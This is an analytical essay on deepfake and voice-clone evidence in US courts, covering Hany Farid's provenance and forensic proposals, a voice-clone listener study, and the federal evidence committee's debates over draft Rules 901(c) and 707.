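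Farid has also proposed that AI companies store a hash, a short code computed from a file, for every image they generate, along with when they made it and for whom. If someone disputed an image in court, the judge could ask OpenAI or Midjourney, "Is this one of yours?" Removing a watermark would not delete the company's record, though an altered copy might no longer match it unless the hash tolerated changes. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had internal systems to determine whether a video came from its own tools.

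Farid is less hopeful about using hashes to take down AI-generated sexual images, because people can generate new ones faster than anyone can list them. Fingerprinting files when they are created avoids that problem. But even if every company that keeps records found no match, a disputed file could still have come from a generator whose maker keeps none.

A cryptographic signature from the camera, a code that lets software detect later changes, would be more useful to someone trying to prove that a recording is genuine. The camera would attach it to information about when and where the recording was made, and the file would also carry a history of any edits. The Content Authenticity Initiative is one effort to spread such tools. Farid wants them in phones, police body cameras, dashboard cameras and CCTV. He sees the obstacle as implementation rather than technology, because people keep old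 devices for years. A signature would not settle every dispute, since a camera that signs its files can still film a staged scene or a fake playing on a screen.

Pfefferkorn worries about people whose recordings have no such signature. In the talk that Starling Lab summarized, she compared owners of $9,000 cameras that have C2PA built in to people with ordinary smartphones. Jurors might disbelieve authentic evidence from the second group, especially if a lawyer encouraged them to distrust anything without a credential. Adding signatures to police cameras first could make this worse, because an officer's video of an arrest would carry a signature while a bystander's would not. Signatures on every phone would narrow the gap, but people who cannot afford new phones would get them last.

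Signatures could also expose people who film anonymously. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) describes a report in which 20 experts call on technology companies to make deepfakes easier to detect without endangering whistleblowers and activists who need to hide their identities.

### AI enhancement of real recordings

Farid is also concerned about investigators who use AI to sharpen a grainy face or license plate. A distant plate may cover so few pixels that several plates would have produced the same blur, and no software can recover which one it was. An AI model fills in likely details based on the pictures in its training data. The result looks crisp, but Farid warns that it may show a face that was never there and implicate the wrong person. He has the same worry about using AI to clean up voices.

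An investigator can make this mistake in good faith with a genuine, signed recording, so proving where the original came from does not prevent it. Police also use AI to match faces in surveillance footage with possible suspects. Sandra Ristovska, the Colorado report's senior author, cited a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition. Running an AI-sharpened face through such a system could add a second error to the first, because the software would search for features the AI had invented.

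Farid says his group is studying when enhancement is appropriate and that there are no quick answers. Ristovska says some judges allow enhancement while others do not, and that not every party can afford it. Showing jurors the original beside the enhanced version would at least let them see how little detail the camera captured.

### "Almost always"

In July 2026, Farid told Here & Now that he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video. In August he told Nixon Peabody that, given a little time, his team could "almost always get to the bottom of it." The two statements are compatible because his tests do not depend on whether something looks real. For example, the shadows in many of his DALL·E 2 images looked plausible but failed his tests.

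But "almost always" can't be converted into an error rate, because Farid did not say how many files his team had examined, how often it had reached an answer or how many answers later evidence had confirmed. Some recordings contain too little information for anyone to reach a firm conclusion, as the experts who examined the vaping video in the Spone case found. His confidence is also hard to reconcile with the July report that deepfakes were getting past tools he had built, unless his newer tools catch what the older ones miss.

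Farid told Scientific American that reliable detection would probably come sooner for live calls than for files. A forger on a call has to produce every frame instantly, while one making a file can work on it all day. Most recordings offered in court are files. In the Nixon Peabody interview, he said his team was "pretty good" at examining important evidence now, but he described the next year or two as a battle. His estimate deserves weight because he is an experienced examiner describing his own work in 2026, but a court should still ask for test results.

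Farid has a commercial interest in the question as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal, which sells software that checks Zoom, Teams and Webex calls for impersonators. The company benefits if people believe both that they cannot spot deepfakes by eye and that specialists can. Its software also reads the C2PA credentials he discusses. When WBUR asked him about AI companies such as OpenAI and Google, he said he had advised on "a few things around online safety," and OpenAI gave him access to DALL·E 2 for his 2022 studies. These ties are fair subjects for cross-examination, although he has criticized OpenAI in public and widespread provenance records could reduce the need for forensic examiners.

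### Who can afford an examination

Farid has said that forensic work is expensive and slow and that experts are "few and far between." Hiring one can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Delfino's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025). Raffaela Spone could not afford to have the videos in her case examined, and a private firm volunteered to examine them only after the case drew press attention.

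In most American civil cases, each side pays its own costs, even if it wins. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a winning party can usually recover only small attendance and travel fees for its experts unless Congress has authorized more. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but the parties typically split the bill. Delfino found no government program that pays for forensic experts in civil cases. A litigant without money may therefore have to settle or drop a valid claim if the other side calls a genuine recording fake.

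Delfino proposes that whoever introduces a deepfake, or alleges that evidence is one, should initially pay for the examination. A party who showed both financial hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim could ask the judge to shift the cost to the other side or appoint an expert at the court's expense. This would discourage baseless deepfake defenses, but someone who has been framed may struggle to show a good-faith basis before an expert has examined the file. On the first day of the Pikesville case, Eiswert had only his denial and a suspicion about who had made the recording. Police found experts for him, but a defendant in a civil suit over the same recording would have had to hire his own.

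## Voice clones and the rules of evidence: Farid's 2025 proposal and the rulemaking debate

A plaintiff who sued Eric Eiswert in federal court over the Pikesville recording could have put it before the jury without an expert, using testimony from a teacher who recognized his voice from staff meetings. Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item, and the fifth is a witness's opinion identifying a voice. The witness must have heard the speaker at some time, in person or over a phone or recording, in circumstances that connect the voice to that speaker.

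When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, the main danger in identifying a voice was that a witness would confuse two people who sounded alike. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. It creates a different danger, because a better clone will make an honest witness more confident that the person said those words.

### How often listeners accept a clone

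Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, measured how well listeners detect clones of strangers' voices. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from recordings, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. The clones repeated things the speakers had said in other recordings, so listeners couldn't identify a clone by its words.

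In the first experiment, 304 listeners each heard 40 pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Some pairs had two clips of one real person, some had a real person and a clone of that person, and some had two real people whom software had rated as sounding alike. The researchers did not tell listeners that some of the voices were AI-generated.

The median listener answered "same person" for 100 percent of the genuine pairs, 83 percent of the pairs that included a clone and 11 percent of the pairs from two similar-sounding people. About a quarter of listeners answered "same person" for every pair that included a clone.

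In the second experiment, another 300 people listened to two labeled examples each of real and AI-generated clips, then heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 67 percent of the real clips and 61 percent of the clones, or 64 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The first experiment gives a rough idea of how much a witness's recognition is worth. Round the three medians to 100, 80 and 10 percent. "Same person" is then ten times as likely for a genuine recording as for a similar stranger's voice, but only 1.25 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a clone. To update a belief, multiply the odds by that ratio:

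odds after = odds before × P("same person" | genuine) / P("same person" | not genuine)

A judge might start out thinking that a recording is equally likely to be genuine or not. A witness's recognition of the voice would then raise the probability that it is genuine from 50 to 91 percent if the only alternative is a similar stranger, but to just 56 percent if the only alternative is a clone. The unrounded medians give nearly the same results.

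Rule 901(b)(5) requires a witness only to identify the speaker. Asking whether the voice sounds real might be slightly more useful than asking whose it is. In the second experiment, listeners were about 1.7 times as likely to call a real clip real as to call a clone real.

The study's largest limitation is that its listeners did not know the speakers. A sister or a colleague might notice a phrase or rhythm that a stranger would miss. Wexler, Barrington and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this in *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court*. They also described the case of Gary Schildhorn, who got a call from what sounded like his son, panicked and saying he was in jail after a car accident. A second caller, posing as a lawyer, told Schildhorn how to pay a $9,000 bond. He was preparing to pay when his real son called. One case can't show how often relatives make this mistake. But the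 rule sets no minimum for how well a witness must know the voice, and the study's listeners are a reasonable stand-in for a witness who met the speaker once.

The clips were also short, about five seconds on average. Longer clips helped people tell real voices from AI, but in the identity experiment, listeners gave more "same person" answers for longer clips. Listeners in both experiments were paying close attention to the voice, while someone who overheard a recording months before a trial may not have been.

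### One added word

Rebecca Wexler, then a law professor at Berkeley, wrote the 2025 article with Barrington, Cooper and Farid. They proposed adding "may" to Rule 901(b), so that the rule would list examples of evidence that "may satisfy the requirement" of authentication. The change would apply to every example, including testimony from a witness who was present, and would let judges decide case by case whether such evidence was enough.

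They would have kept the rest of the rule, including the low standard of proof and the requirement that the other side object in time. They argued that any problems with those features would apply to many kinds of physical evidence, not just AI.

Their main argument was that if a witness recognizes the voice, the current rules "would arguably require the judge to admit the recording" even when an expert has reliable forensic proof that it is fake.

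That premise is doubtful, because Rule 901(b) concerns authentication, and an authenticated recording can still be excluded under another rule. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury, among other harms, substantially outweighs its value as proof. A recording that is almost certainly fake has little value as a record of what someone said. But Rule 403 is an unreliable safeguard here, because judges applying it often leave credibility to the jury and assume that the jury will believe the evidence.

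Rule 901 itself may also let a judge exclude a recording that no reasonable jury would accept as authentic. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges deciding questions of this kind to consider all the evidence and ask whether a jury could reasonably find the disputed fact. Under that approach, the rule's listed examples of authentication are enough when nothing serious contradicts them. Wexler and colleagues gave no example of a judge who had admitted a recording after reliable proof that it was fake.

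Adding "may" would remove the argument that a judge has no choice. It would do little in a closer case, such as when an examiner concludes that a recording is a clone but the supposed speaker's former business partner swears that the voice is real. If reasonable jurors could believe the partner, the recording would still reach them under the low standard that the proposal preserves.

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, the defendant said that the voice on a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts rules as the Advisory Committee's reporter, objected that deepfakes "can fool people who have personal knowledge of someone's voice." His account of the case mentions no forensic evidence of fakery, so it doesn't show how the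 judge would have treated such evidence.

The "may satisfy" idea reached the committee in November 2025. The published minutes (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) do not name who proposed the idea, but the wording matches the article's. Capra recommended rejecting it. Everyone agreed that it would leave Rule 901(b) "essentially standardless," and the committee dropped it.

The proposal gave judges no guidance on when a recognized voice is not enough. Two judges could hear the same witness and the same expert and reach opposite results without either making a legal error. Calling the proposal "standardless" overstates the problem, however, since the general standard in Rule 901(a) would have remained.

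### Draft Rule 901(c) and its shifting burden

The committee preferred its own draft, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did, so simply calling the item a deepfake is not enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

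The second step would change the result in many voice cases. Suppose forensic evidence leaves a judge 60 percent confident that a recording is a clone. At the ratio of 1.25, a witness who recognized the voice would lower that only to about 55 percent, and the judge would have to exclude the recording. Under the present rule, the same witness would probably get it admitted.

Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a working draft that Capra circulated in September 2026. The draft requires reasonable notice before trial and covers documents as well as recordings. According to its explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can deceive such a witness. That reasoning applies better to a witness who only recognizes a voice than to one who made the recording. The witness who made it knows whether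 the call took place, so the question is whether that witness is lying.

Capra also proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, unexplained edits, the lack of an original file and gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper. The list would help a person who has been framed and cannot yet afford an expert, but it could also make the first step easier than its supporters expect. Judge Singas, dissenting in *Matter of M.S.*, praised the draft because it would require evidence from anyone alleging a deepfake. Yet the hacker in that case had kept clips cut from a feed that nobody recovered, so the list might have let the challengers past the first step. The county would then have had to rely on the details that Singas thought a forger could not have produced.

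The facts Brinsa lists include "independent evidence that contradicts the item" but not the speaker's own denial under oath, which is the most obvious evidence in a voice case. If a denial were enough, almost any litigant willing to risk perjury could force a hearing. But someone whose voice a stranger has cloned may have nothing else to offer at first.

### Other ways to divide the work between judge and jury

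Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, the retired judge and the computer scientist who spoke at the 2024 bar association webinar, proposed a different test. In an early version, a challenger would have to show that an item was more likely than not fake. The other side could then get it admitted by showing that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect. A recording that a judge has found to be probably fake should rarely meet that second requirement, so the outcome would usually depend on the challenger's initial showing, which is hard to make without an expert. Capra did not like the proposal, according to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*.

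| Approach | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 now | Nothing | Enough to support a finding that it is genuine |
| "May satisfy" (Wexler and colleagues) | Nothing fixed | The same, but a listed example might not be enough |
| Grimm and Grossman, early version | That it is probably fake | That its value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
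| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough to support a finding that AI fabricated it | That it is probably genuine |

Rebecca Delfino's plan to have judges instead of juries decide authenticity would go further than any of these. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). Capra has since used part of her reasoning, arguing in an April 2026 memo that judges would be better than jurors at identifying deepfakes, especially because they would see more of them.

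In the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier that Legal Theory Blog summarized, legal training did not improve participants' judgments, which gives some reason for doubt. A judge's advantage is more likely to come from procedure. Before trial, a judge can hear from both sides' experts, order a party to produce the original file and exclude a fake before any juror hears it.

Law professor Ed Cheng thinks no new rule is needed. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will ask whether they trust the person presenting them. He adds that courts have no special rule for mistaken eyewitnesses either, and rely on cross-examination and experts. Capra replied that deepfakes would fool many jurors before attitudes changed, and that general suspicion would then hurt genuine recordings too. Voice clones pose a further difficulty for Cheng's argument,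 because a trustworthy witness may sincerely vouch for a clone.

### Draft Rule 707

The committee also drafted Rule 707, which covers AI output that a party openly presents as such. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, the judge would have to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements for expert testimony. Rule 707 would not apply to a deepfake that someone passes off as an ordinary recording.

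The rule would still matter for footage sharpened by AI and for detectors' scores, both of which concern Farid. A party might offer either one through a police officer who cannot explain how the software works. Nicole Owens, who directs the federal defender office in Idaho, supported the rule and told the committee that outputs of this kind already reach court through such witnesses.

The Justice Department opposed it, arguing that existing rules are enough. In its letter, the department also warned that a crime laboratory could win a challenge to one of its tools and face the same challenge in the next case, while a single loss might be held against it everywhere. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the department, had earlier objected to a suggested comment that judges consider whether independent researchers can get licenses to test the software, saying this would count against government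 programs. The government has an interest in keeping its software easy to use in court, but defendants have an equally plain interest in being able to test it.

Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported from a January hearing that other lawyers were also skeptical. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments.

### Why the committee has waited

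In its December 2024 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) said it was prudent to see how courts handled deepfakes before proposing a rule, because the existing rules might be flexible enough. It wanted to agree on wording in the meantime so that it could respond if problems arose. In May 2025 it recommended publishing Rule 707 for comment and kept Rule 901(c) in reserve.

At the November 2025 meeting, Capra said trial judges had told him they often heard deepfake arguments, even though few appeared in published opinions. Shapiro took this as a sign that the current rules were working. It could equally mean that judges were handling the arguments inconsistently without anyone keeping track. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, agreed that courts had long dealt successfully with forgeries but wanted better information, which led to the survey of federal judges in January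 2026.

Capra reported that most survey respondents favored a deepfake rule, but only a minority of those who had faced a deepfake challenge wanted the committee to consider one. Brinsa describes a case that one judge mentioned in a survey response, in which an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the indictment dismissed. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. Either way, draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the authentication rules don't bind grand juries and the draft applies only when someone challenges the evidence.

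Capra's stronger example was *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case in which the plaintiffs submitted AI-generated videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice and mismatched mouth movements, and dismissed the case as a sanction. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to examine them. Capra argued that Rule 901(c) would have made the parties do that work. He also pointed out that a rule published for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and that the committee could withdraw it if deepfakes remained rare.

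The committee nevertheless postponed both drafts in May 2026. According to Brinsa, Furman thought getting the rule right justified a year's delay. On the same timetable, a draft published in spring 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

### The October 2026 meeting

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She also said watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not tell media made by recent models from authentic material.

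Anderson's forecast is much bleaker than Farid's claim in August that his team could "almost always" reach an answer. If forensic tests stop working, parties will have to meet the second step of Rule 901(c) with provenance records, original devices and testimony about who kept the file. Brinsa notes that at most two of Capra's eight suggested facts concern what a person could see or hear in the item itself. Police departments and large companies usually keep provenance records, but a tenant with a forwarded voicemail may have none.

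Farid was also on the panel, but Brinsa reports none of his remarks. The 2025 article does not discuss draft Rule 901(c). It defends the low standard of proof, which the draft would raise once a challenger had produced evidence of fakery, but this does not establish what Farid thinks of the draft.

The committee has not approved draft Rule 901(c), even for public comment, or sent draft Rule 707 forward for adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Rule 901(b)(5) is unchanged, so a witness who recognizes a voice can still authenticate a recording of it.
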